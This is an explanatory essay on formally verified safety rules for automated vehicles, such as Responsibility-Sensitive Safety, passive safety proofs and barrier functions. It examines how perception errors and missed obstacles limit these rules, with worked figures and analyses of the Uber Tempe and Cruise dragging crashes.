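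If the rear car keeps the original distance of 29.35 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) even though it responded exactly as RSS requires. A higher value of *B* makes such collisions rarer, but the car has to drive more defensively. At the extreme, it has to treat every car in front as if it were standing still, and traffic can't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, so that everyone knows which assumptions a driver may make.

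Shortening the response time is the most commercially attractive way to reduce the safe distance. In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff calculate this distance at 110 km/h, with the rear car braking at 5.8 m/s² and the front car at up to 11 m/s². It is 90 metres with a human response time of 1 second and 40 metres with 0.03 seconds, which they take as typical of an automated system. The two-second rule gives 61 metres, so the automated car could follow much more closely than careful human drivers do, but it would have little slack if it recognised late that the car ahead was braking.

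### Objects the car knows it cannot see

The fourth rule covers places the car cannot see, such as a road behind a fence. RSS lets the car assume that hidden road users keep to certain speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority, and that they have responded properly to everyone around them. Without an assumed limit on speed, the car could never pull out of a side road, because a sufficiently fast car could always arrive in time to hit it. Within these assumptions, the car must drive as though every hidden spot contained a road user moving at the worst possible speed. A car leaving a side road therefore creeps forward until it can see far enough.

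These assumptions are convenient, but some are risky. On a motorway, the car ahead may be hiding a stationary vehicle. To stop in time from 30 m/s, a following car that brakes at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 metres back, further than many drivers do. RSS lets the follower assume that the car ahead has kept its own safe distance. If that car swerves round the stationary vehicle at the last moment, the follower may crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is then clearly responsible, because the follower made a permitted assumption and the car that swerved wasn't in the collision. RSS also lets a car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run into its path.

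The corollary about universal compliance also covers hidden objects, but the written proof is incomplete. It considers two road users hidden from each other by a third, but doesn't discuss road users hidden from each other by a building.

The occlusion rule does not help with objects that are in view but undetected. RSS requires a normal proper response from what it calls the exposure time, the first moment at which nothing blocks the straight line between the object and the car. A mattress in an open lane has passed its exposure time whether or not the detector has recognised it. The rule does not make the car drive more cautiously there, because the software treats that stretch of road as visible and empty. The software can apply the rule only to areas it has identified as hidden, and it needs perception to identify them. If a fence is missing from the object list, the software does not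 treat the area behind it as hidden.

If the undetected object were a stopped car, then under a literal reading of RSS the car that ran into it would be to blame, since the stopped car was exposed and the other did not respond. Under the passive orientation safety of Mitsch and colleagues, the same crash could count as a collision with something invisible, and the robot would not be to blame. The RSS assignment of blame is more sensible, but the RSS proof doesn't rule out the crash, because it applies only to cars that respond properly.

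Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. When they turn from the safety rules to planner design, they assume for the moment "an utopic sensing state, that faithfully represents the world around us". They address sensing errors later in the paper, with a separate argument about redundant sensors.

### What formal proofs confirmed and corrected

The original proofs were written for human readers. Crisafulli and colleagues rebuilt the model in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose proof assistant, and found that parts of the argument did not hold, although its conclusion did. The faulty step was to infer that two cars had not collided during a time interval because the front car was ahead at both the beginning and the end. In the model, a fast, braking rear car can pass through a slow, accelerating front car, which would be a crash on the road, and be behind it again by the end of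 the interval. Hasuo shows that comparing the beginning and the end works in the worst case that the distance formula describes, but it doesn't work for every combination of movements.

Crisafulli and colleagues replaced the argument with an invariant. It requires the gap always to exceed the rear car's braking distance minus the front car's, or zero if that difference is negative. For two cars at 20 m/s, this is 40 − 25 = 15 metres, so a car at the safe distance of 29.35 metres has 14.35 metres to spare. In the worst case, the rear car speeds up to 21 m/s over the next half-second while the front car slows to 16 m/s, and the gap shrinks to 28.1 metres. The braking distances are then 44.1 and 16 metres, so the invariant requires 28.1 metres and no margin is left. From then on the rear car brakes, and each metre it travels shortens its braking distance by at least a metre.

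The proof of this invariant takes 700 lines, and extending it to any number of cars in a lane takes about 100 more. Crisafulli and colleagues also proved that a shorter distance is enough if the car uses its actual acceleration in the formula instead of the maximum. In the example, a car holding a steady speed would need 25 metres instead of 29.35, and could avoid some abrupt switching between accelerating and braking.

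The proof for sideways movement was much harder, because a car correcting a drift to the left can pass straight into a drift to the right, whereas a braking car ends up standing still. This proof needed 64 case distinctions.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to verify the lengthwise rules for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions. They left the sideways rules for later work. They also proved that the safe distance is as short as it can be under RSS's assumptions. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. The formula therefore has no spare margin, and any allowance for a wrong distance or speed has to be added separately.

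The Isabelle work lists the assumptions of RSS more bluntly than the original paper. The first is "Sensors are perfect", meaning that every car knows the true position, speed and acceleration of every other. Another is that nobody confuses different kinds of road users, such as cars and pedestrians. Isabelle checked the reasoning from these assumptions, so the corrected proof is more trustworthy than the original but depends just as much on correct perception.

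Other work extends RSS to tasks that require more than avoiding collisions. A car that has to change lanes twice and stop at a particular place on the hard shoulder could obey the original rules by braking to a halt in a traffic lane and never get there. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes the original rules as necessary but not enough for this task. Hasuo and colleagues' goal-aware RSS is meant to guarantee that the car reaches its goal without colliding on the way.

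According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the method uses a program logic whose statements have four parts. Each statement means that if a condition *P* holds when a driving program *α* starts, then *α* finishes, a goal *Q* holds at the end, and a safety condition *S* holds throughout. To verify the pull-over manoeuvre, the researchers divide it into steps and work backwards. They calculate what must be true before the final stop, then before the last lane change, and so on, until they have a condition that the car can check before starting the manoeuvre. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the same logic for intersections.

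Each of the many kinds of driving scenario needs its own rule and its own proof. Hasuo points out that a whole drive is proved safe only if a rule applies at every moment. Where none applies, the ordinary planner drives without a safety proof. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because a proved rule stays proved and the collection can only grow.

### Brakes, hills and ice

The formula can be wrong even with a perfect object list, because it also depends on how well both cars can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this dependence. Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, funded the work and employed Weast, so the criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

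Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², the rear car would stop so much sooner that the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But during its half-second response time the rear car may be accelerating while the front car is already braking, and it then needs another 0.75 seconds of braking to match the front car's speed. By then it has gained almost 1.9 metres. If it was following at 1 metre, it has hit the front car, although its calculated stopping point is well behind the front car's. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case. The original proof avoids the problem by assuming that the front car brakes harder, which is not true of every pair of cars.

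Their other objections are about the values that go into the formula. On a road surface that allows braking at 6.9 m/s² on the level, a 10 percent downhill slope reduces this to about 5.9. Tyres have less grip left for braking in a bend. Brakes fade when they overheat and weaken when they are wet. The rear car can't know whether the driver in front has fitted better brakes or tyres, and two cars on the same stretch of snow may have different grip if one is in a cleared track and the other is just beside it on ice.

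Koopman and colleagues calculate the effect on the safe distance for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (*g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at 1 g at most, the rear car needs about 40 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A car that always kept the longer distance would be safe in this respect, but few people would want to use it or drive near it.

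Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different parameters for wet or icy roads. Koopman and colleagues develop this into a system of what they call micro-ODDs. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, and a micro-ODD is a small part of it, such as a flat, dry motorway at about 55 miles per hour. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst conditions within each micro-ODD, and the car switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change. It can also switch early, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or when a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow.

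This keeps the proofs exact but leaves uncertainty about whether the car has chosen the right part, which Koopman and colleagues treat as a matter of probability. They leave the mathematics of switching between parts for later work. The proposal seems better than assuming a single worst case for all roads, but it also requires perception to identify the road conditions. If a car mistakes ice for wet asphalt, it will rely on a proof that is valid for wet asphalt but doesn't apply to the ice it is driving on.

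### What IEEE 2846 took over

Regulators and companies adopted only part of RSS in the best-known standard that followed it. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, on the assumptions used in safety models for automated driving. It took up the idea that a safety model should state its assumptions about other road users, and it requires manufacturers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour. The working group's slides, in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), use the example of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian near the road to jump sideways into it at any moment.

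The standard leaves out much of what makes RSS a safety model. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), it doesn't prescribe how the automated car should behave or how to test for conformity, and it doesn't guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard's assumptions concern only movement and that regulators or manufacturers have to refine them. A Chinese industry standard from 2019 stays closer to RSS. Mobileye reports that this standard bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on RSS.

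IEEE 2846 excludes "sources of uncertainty, such as prediction or perception errors" from its scope and does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios (IEEE, 2022). A manufacturer could therefore adopt all of the standard's assumptions about how other road users move and still sell a car that does not detect some of those road users.

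## Which perception errors a safety margin can absorb and which it cannot

If engineers know that a sensor may be wrong by up to half a metre, they can add half a metre to the safety distance, and the proof holds again. This works when an error changes a number in the formula by no more than a known amount. A longer distance doesn't help when the perception system misses an object entirely, because the software never applies the formula to that object.

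### The robot's own position and speed

In the passive-safety model of Mitsch and colleagues, a robot travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate only if obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s are more than 17.4 metres away. Three variants of the model (numbered 8 to 10 in the 2016 version) each allow a bounded error in one thing that the original assumes is known exactly. KeYmaera proved passive safety for all three.

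In Model 8, the controller gets a measured position at the start of each cycle instead of the robot's true position. The measured position may lie anywhere within *Δₚ* of the true one. The controller bases every decision on the measurement, while the equations of motion continue from the true position. The robot is still passively safe if the controller adds *Δₚ* to the required distance, so allowing for an error of up to 0.5 metres raises that distance from 17.4 metres to 17.9. If the measured distance is greater than 17.9 metres, the true distance must be greater than 17.4. The errors don't add up over time, because the robot takes a fresh measurement in every cycle.

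Model 10 does the same for speed. The controller reads a speed *v̂* that may be wrong by up to *Δᵥ*, and it uses *v̂* + *Δᵥ* wherever the formula contains the robot's speed. With a reading of 10 m/s and an error of up to 0.5 m/s, the required distance is about 18.8 metres. The same error adds more distance at higher speeds, 1.4 metres at 10 m/s and 3.4 metres at 30 m/s, because stopping distance depends on the square of speed.

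Model 10 still needs one exact reading, because its controller checks that the robot's true speed is zero before letting it stay put. Mitsch and colleagues argue that a robot should be able to tell when it has stopped even if its speed readings are imprecise, which seems fair for a wheeled vehicle.

Model 9 deals with the brakes and motor rather than perception. They may deliver any fraction of what the controller commanded, down to a known minimum. If the brakes deliver only 80 percent of the commanded force, the robot needs 21.2 metres, which is more than the roughly 19.3 metres it would need for the position and speed errors combined.

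None of the three models covers an error in the obstacle's position, which is usually harder to measure than the robot's own. A margin can absorb a bounded error there in the same way, because the formula uses only the distance between the two. If the robot's position is off by at most 0.5 metres and the obstacle's by at most 1 metre, the distance is off by at most 1.5 metres, so a measured 18.9 metres guarantees the required 17.4. Camera estimates tend to get worse with distance, so a percentage may describe their error better. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an error of 10 percent feasible for reasonably priced sensors, but an error of only 10 centimetres at 150 metres unrealistic. If the measured distance may be up to 10 percent too long, the robot has to measure at least 19.2 metres to be sure of 17.4.

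All of this depends on the error never exceeding its bound. Mitsch and colleagues allow errors to follow any distribution that is cut off at a guaranteed limit. They note that putting a probabilistic bound into the formula gives only a probability of safety. Suppose a position error stays below 0.5 metres in 99.9 percent of measurements. A robot that makes five decisions a second makes 18,000 an hour, so the error exceeds the bound about 18 times an hour on average. Most of those errors will be harmless because no obstacle will be near the safety margin at the time, but the theorem doesn't apply to them.

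An error larger than the assumed bound is not always disastrous. If the robot allows for 0.5 metres of error but the actual error is 2 metres, it may accelerate when a pedestrian is 15.9 metres away. If the pedestrian keeps walking straight towards it, the robot will have braked to about 2.4 m/s (8.5 km/h) when they collide. If the pedestrian stands still, the robot will stop with room to spare.

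### Misreading the car ahead

Perception errors have the same kind of effect on RSS. In the earlier example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the rear car needs a gap of 29.4 metres. If the perception system measures the front car's speed as 22 m/s, the formula gives that car a stopping distance of 30.25 metres instead of 25, and the required gap falls to 24.1 metres. The rear car may then follow about 5 metres too closely while its software classifies the gap as safe.

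The table compares this error with others. In each case, the front car brakes at 8 m/s² when the rear car is at the shortest gap it accepts, and the rear car then responds as badly as RSS permits.

| Error | Shortest gap accepted | Speed when the rear car hits the front car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 m | no collision |
| Gap overestimated by 3 m | 26.4 m | 5.5 m/s |
| Front car's speed read as 22 m/s | 24.1 m | 7.2 m/s |
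| Own speed read as 18 m/s | 20.4 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Front car missing from the list | any gap | up to 20 m/s |

The three measurement errors cause collisions at reduced speed, because the car brakes, but too late. Engineers can prevent these collisions by calculating the safe distance from the least favourable value within the sensor's error range. If the front car's measured speed may be wrong by 2 m/s, the software should treat a reading of 20 m/s as 18 m/s, which makes the safe distance 34.1 metres.

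Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think such errors will rarely matter. They argue that a planner designed for a comfortable ride keeps well beyond the minimum safe distance, so reasonable measurement errors are unlikely to make a dangerous situation look safe. That is plausible on an open road, but the proof does not assume this extra distance, which shrinks in dense traffic as other cars move into any large gap. Strauss and Mitsch showed that the RSS distance itself includes no spare margin.

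### Wrong types, priorities and lanes

A wrong label can also put a wrong number into the formula. If the ground robot uses a separate speed limit for each type of obstacle and perception labels a pedestrian as a stationary object, the robot uses a limit of zero and accepts a distance of 12.9 metres when it needs 17.4. If perception labels a cyclist who can ride at 6 m/s as a pedestrian, the robot accepts 17.4 metres when it needs 26.5.

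The number of road user types is limited, so engineers can absorb this error by using the highest speed of any type that the detector might have confused with the one it reports. But the resulting margin is large. If the detector can't reliably tell pedestrians from cyclists, the robot has to stay 26.5 metres from every pedestrian, and using separate speed limits for the two has no benefit.

Errors about priority are harder to cover with extra distance. Under RSS, a car on a fast road may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there, but on a residential street the pedestrian has priority and the car has to be cautious. At a crossing with signals, priority depends on the lights. Suppose the car mistakes a red light for green and approaches at 14 m/s (50 km/h), when it needs about 30 metres to stop. A pedestrian with a green light steps out 20 metres ahead. RSS requires a car with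 priority to brake for anyone who enters the road at a safe distance, but this pedestrian is too close. A margin would help only if the car approached every green light as if it were red.

In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead, a 5-metre error makes the vehicle appear to be at the roadside when it is in the car's lane. With the parameters used above, a car at 30 m/s has to keep 111 metres from a stationary vehicle in its lane. It therefore has 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to correct the error before it breaks the rule.

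Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond by measuring position along the road as a percentage of the distance and position across it in lane widths. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of 5 metres then counts as 1.4 lanes rather than 3 percent of the distance. They prove that if errors in these units are small enough with probability 1 − *δ*, and the planner's scoring of manoeuvres changes only gradually with them, then the manoeuvre it chooses is close to the best one with the same probability. They call such perception "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The result concerns comfort, and it leaves misses and ghosts to the probability *δ*. The units also matter for safety, because a margin of a few percent of the distance would look adequate in this example but would not keep the vehicle in the correct lane.

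### Missing objects

In the theorem for any number of obstacles, "every obstacle" means every real one, but the car can check only those on its list. If engineers add a margin *m* to the required distance *D*, the program checks that every listed obstacle is further away than *D* + *m*. It does not check a mattress that is missing from the list. If the list is empty, the condition is true for every value of *m* because no listed obstacle can violate it, so even a margin of a kilometre would not make the car brake.

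Adding a check that reads the same list, such as an RSS check or a ModelPlex monitor, can't help either. If perception produces the same lists for a road with a mattress on it and for an empty one, a check that reads only those lists must do the same thing on both. Any alarm it raised for the mattress would also go off on the empty road, so the car could never drive on a clear motorway.

The argument applies to objects that perception has never listed. If the mattress was listed a moment ago and then vanishes, a monitor that compares successive lists can detect the change. A safety margin can also absorb a miss that is certain to be short. Suppose a detector updates the list every 0.1 seconds and never misses an object more than three times in a row. This adds at most 0.3 seconds to the response time, which raises the RSS distance in the example from 29.4 metres to 38.3. But someone has to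 justify the limit of three misses. A detector that fails to recognise a mattress because its training data contained nothing similar may fail on every image until the car reaches it.

Recognising an obstacle very late helps little. A car travelling at 20 m/s that first recognises a stationary obstacle 20 metres away covers 10 metres during its half-second response time. If it then brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 17 m/s.

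### Ghosts

Ghosts, or detections of objects that don't exist, don't threaten passive safety because the controller may always brake, but the braking puts the vehicle behind at risk. RSS requires a car travelling at 20 m/s to start its proper response when a stationary object is detected less than 54.4 metres ahead, even if the object isn't real. After the response time, the car must brake at 5 m/s² or harder.

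Suppose a driver following 20 metres behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² for an object that isn't there, the two cars stop bumper to bumper. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). Under RSS, the driver is responsible, because a car with a one-second response time should have been 44 metres back. If every driver kept the RSS distance, no false detection could cause this kind of collision. On real roads many drivers follow more closely than that, and some of them will hit an automated car that brakes for nothing.

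A longer safety distance makes ghosts a bigger problem because the car reacts to ones further away. Engineers can instead have the software wait until an object has appeared in several successive images. This removes brief ghosts but delays the response to real objects. Waiting an extra 0.3 seconds requires the same 9 metres of safety distance as allowing for three missed detections.

### Barrier functions with room for error

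Control theorists often describe safety with a *control barrier function*, a function *h* of the system's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. A controller keeps the system safe if *h* never falls faster than a permitted rate *α*(*h*), which shrinks to zero as *h* does, so that *h* cannot fall at all at the boundary. In practice, the controller takes the command it would otherwise issue and finds the nearest one that respects this limit.

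Suppose a car is approaching a wall, must stay at least 2 metres from it, and can set its speed *v* directly. If *d* is its distance from the wall, then *h* = *d* − 2, which falls at the rate *v*. With *α*(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the car may drive at up to 0.5(*d* − 2) metres per second, which is 10 m/s at 22 metres and 1 m/s at 4 metres.

The limit assumes that the controller has the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider a controller that has only an estimate, with an error of at most *ε*. They lower the rate at which *h* may fall by

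*ε*(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃‖*u*‖),

where *u* is the command and ‖*u*‖ its strength. The constant *L*₁ limits how much the effect of the system's own motion on *h* can differ between neighbouring states, *L*₂ does the same for *α*(*h*), and *L*₃ for the effect of the command. Multiplied by *ε*, they give the largest difference that the error can make. Dean and colleagues prove that if *h* meets the stricter condition, a controller that applies it to the estimated state, and whose commands don't change too abruptly from state to state, keeps the true state safe.

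For the car and the wall, *L*₁ and *L*₃ are zero and *L*₂ is 0.5. The speed limit becomes 0.5(*d* − 2 − *ε*), so allowing for an error of up to 0.5 metres lowers it from 10 m/s to 9.75 m/s at a measured distance of 22 metres. This is equivalent to the extra half-metre in Model 8. The general version also covers errors in angles and speeds, and cases in which a strong command is risky because its effect depends on a state that the controller estimates only roughly.

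If the error is too large, there may be no command that satisfies the stricter condition. Dean and colleagues therefore derive a requirement on perception by calculating, for each state, the largest error that still leaves the controller a safe command. Engineers can then collect more training images for the states that tolerate the least error. The error bound has to hold at every state, whereas machine learning research usually concerns average error, and Dean and colleagues leave that gap to future work. They also describe a common practical fix, letting the controller violate the condition slightly at a high penalty. The controller then always finds a command, but the command is no longer certain to be safe.

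Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to stay balanced. When they shifted the measured tilt by a constant 0.2, an ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, and the robust version kept it inside. They got the same outcome when they estimated position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. In that test, the largest error on the robust controller's run was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it was set to tolerate, so the theorem didn't strictly cover the run, although the Segway stayed safe.

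The theorem also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely. A camera image in which a lorry hides a pedestrian violates this assumption, since the image would look the same if nobody were there. The state is a fixed set of numbers, seven for the Segway, and each may be slightly wrong. A bound on those errors does not cover a mattress that perception has missed, because no number in the state represents it.

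### RSS with uncertain perception

*PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety, 2020), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, uses a detector's uncertainty to make the RSS rules themselves suitably cautious. If an object could be either a pedestrian or a cyclist, for example, the car can restrict itself to manoeuvres safe for both. The method needs the detector's uncertainty to be calibrated, so that of many objects reported as pedestrians with 90 percent confidence, about 90 percent are pedestrians.

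*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes how to use this approach to test perception errors as well. Testers compare the actions permitted on the road as perception reports it with those permitted according to a more reliable reference. Perception creates a potential risk if it allows an action that the reference forbids. Reading the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20 fails this test, because the car behind may then follow at 25 metres without braking. Reading it as 18 m/s passes, because this only restricts the car behind further.

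A miss fails the test whenever the missed object would have restricted the car's actions. The test is therefore good for finding dangerous misses afterwards, when a reference is available, but the car has no reference while driving. Ghost objects always pass, because an extra object can only remove permitted actions. That agrees with how RSS assigns blame, but it ignores the danger to the driver behind if the car brakes for a ghost.

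Later work by Salay and colleagues replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure called incurred severity. It compares the worst harm that could follow from the car's action on the perceived road with the worst that could follow from its action on the reference road. According to the 2021 review, their case study dealt with uncertainty about a road user's type and left uncertainty about an object's existence, position and speed to future work. In slides from 2019, Czarnecki lists the uncertainties that PURSS addresses as wrong labels, labels that are not specific enough, and wrong quantities, but does not include missing objects.

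*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) lets engineers choose a risk threshold and then enlarge the zone that the car keeps clear until the probability that the true RSS zone is larger falls below that threshold. The calculation is simple when only one speed is uncertain. If the front car's measured speed is 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and errors follow a normal distribution, its true speed is below 17.7 m/s only 1 percent of the time, so a gap of about 35 metres is too short in only 1 percent of cases. For a threshold of 0.1 percent, the gap is 36.5 metres.

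The calculation that a slightly larger margin adds much more safety assumes that perception errors follow a normal distribution even far from the average, where there are few measurements to check this. A tracker that occasionally confuses two cars produces large errors much more often than a normal distribution predicts.

### A separate check for missed obstacles

No safety margin can make up for an object that perception misses, so a remedy has to use information that isn't in the object list. Hasuo mentions research on detecting inconsistencies between data from different kinds of sensor. However, Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu (2026) write in *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* that existing approaches to safe navigation assume perfect detection of hazards.

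*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses missed obstacles directly. In this design, a learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer searches the lidar data for obstacles with a much simpler geometric algorithm. If the learned system has missed an obstacle that matters, the safety layer overrides it and brakes.

The algorithm does not identify what it finds, but it is simple enough that earlier researchers could derive when it must succeed. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* here depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm therefore can't miss an obstacle of a given height within a certain range, and that range determines a maximum safe speed. If that range were 40 metres for a mattress, the formula for stationary obstacles would allow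 at most 18.6 m/s (67 km/h) with the brakes, acceleration and reaction time of the ground-robot example. Missing the mattress from farther away would then be harmless, because the algorithm is guaranteed to detect it by 40 metres, which leaves enough room to stop.

An earlier version of the design, Perception Simplex, treated everything in the field of view as if it were in the car's lane, and its only response was a full stop, so it braked for many obstacles that the car would have passed safely. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking in two ways. First, the safety layer can send the position of a missed obstacle back to the planner, which may then find a safe way round it. Second, the safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are to choose its response. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next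 lane, and ignores obstacles further to the side.

Safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to rely on a learned one. Bansal and colleagues prove that a verified safety layer can use a learned lane estimate and keep its original guarantee, provided that the lane estimate and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other. The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection while everything else works, so in those cases the lane estimate is correct and the safety layer still brakes.

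When lane and obstacle faults occur together, the new design reduces the risk of unsafe behaviour less than Perception Simplex does. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault misleads the planner, *f*₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of unsafe behaviour is then *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ without a safety layer, *f*₁ with Perception Simplex, and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with the new design. With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.5 and *f*₃ = 0.4, these probabilities are 60, 20 and 36 percent.

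Bansal and colleagues say the new design adds no failure modes, because lane faults were already outside the guarantee. That is true of the guarantee, but a passenger would notice the difference between 20 and 36 percent. If the learned system misses a mattress and also misplaces the lane boundary, the old design brakes, while the new one may only release the accelerator. The two faults may also be less separate than the proof requires, because in the system Bansal and colleagues tested, a single learned model produces both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates from the same camera and lidar data. One bad input could therefore cause both faults.

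They tested the lane-based part in the driving simulator CARLA, in clear weather and without other traffic, using parked obstacles hidden from the learned system. That system can't accept instructions from a safety layer, so they tested the replanning part separately, with a different planner in another simulator. The guarantee covers only errors about whether an obstacle exists, and it assumes that the sensors work and that the obstacle stands still or moves away. It therefore covers a mattress on a motorway, if the mattress is tall enough for the lidar algorithm and the car is slow enough, but not a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

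## What crash, recall and disengagement records show about perception

A proof about a planner doesn't protect against an object that perception has missed, so its practical value depends partly on how often perception causes the failure. Investigators have documented fatal crashes in which perception failed. But the counts available for automated vehicles don't show that perception errors cause most failures, and in several well-recorded cases the car had detected the object and still drove badly.

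### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the SUV with an experimental automated driving system (ADS), a system that does all the driving under defined conditions. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* uses the car's own data to reconstruct what the software had listed from one moment to the next.

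The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand lane. The woman came from the left, away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the SUV hit her, when she was roughly 110 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Type on the object list | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's way |
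| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's way |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. According to the NTSB, the software could have predicted a mid-block crossing only if it had continually classified the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

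The list therefore contained her position throughout, with the wrong type and often without a usable speed. That would have been enough for the passive-safety controller of Mitsch and colleagues, which needs only an obstacle's position and a limit on its speed. With the brakes and reaction time of the earlier examples, a car at 20 m/s must start braking when someone who may walk at 2 m/s is 54 metres away. The SUV reached that distance about 2.8 seconds before the impact and would have stopped short of her if it had started braking then. But the controller would also have braked for anyone standing on the pavement, so it would be unusable on a road like this one.

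RSS is practical on such a road because it takes lanes and sideways movement into account, but it would have done worse here. With the input "vehicle, driving along the left lane" or "unknown object, stationary", an RSS check would have classed the sideways distance as safe. It would have signalled danger only 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the woman was partly in the SUV's lane and about 28 metres away. RSS requires about 52 metres for a stationary object at that speed. If the SUV had responded half a second after the signal and braked at 5 m/s², it would have hit her at roughly 32 mph instead of 39.

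At 1.2 seconds before impact, the list showed a bicycle in the SUV's path, which was roughly correct. The software classed this as an emergency but, as designed, suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to take over. It did not alert her at the start of that second. By the end, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

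About 22 metres remained when the suppression began. Police estimated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Even with a 0.2-second delay for the brakes to build up force, the impact speed would have been around 14 mph. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression, which made the planner wait, because false alarms from perception could make the car manoeuvre violently.

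Uber later changed both parts. The new software kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer suppressed braking. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber did not report how much each change contributed to this result.

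The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Someone choosing a single technical cause for this crash could defend perception, because the system kept changing the object's classification, prediction, because it discarded the object's earlier positions, or planning, because it delayed its response by a second.

### The Cruise dragging, 2023

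On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published Exponent's report in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in one of the car's cameras from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so it had no record of a person under the car when it initiated the pullover.

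This is a much clearer case of missed detection than the Tempe crash. Both the KeYmaera controllers and RSS forbid a stationary car from driving off when an obstacle is too close, but they would have allowed the robotaxi to move because nobody was on its list of detected objects.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software's response to a collision so that the car would stay put in a case like this one. The remedy did not depend on better detection of people under cars. A planner can follow a rule to stay put even with an incomplete object list, as long as it knows a collision has happened. The distance formulas in the planner proofs don't include such a rule because they are meant to prevent the collision.

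### Stationary cars on motorways, 2024

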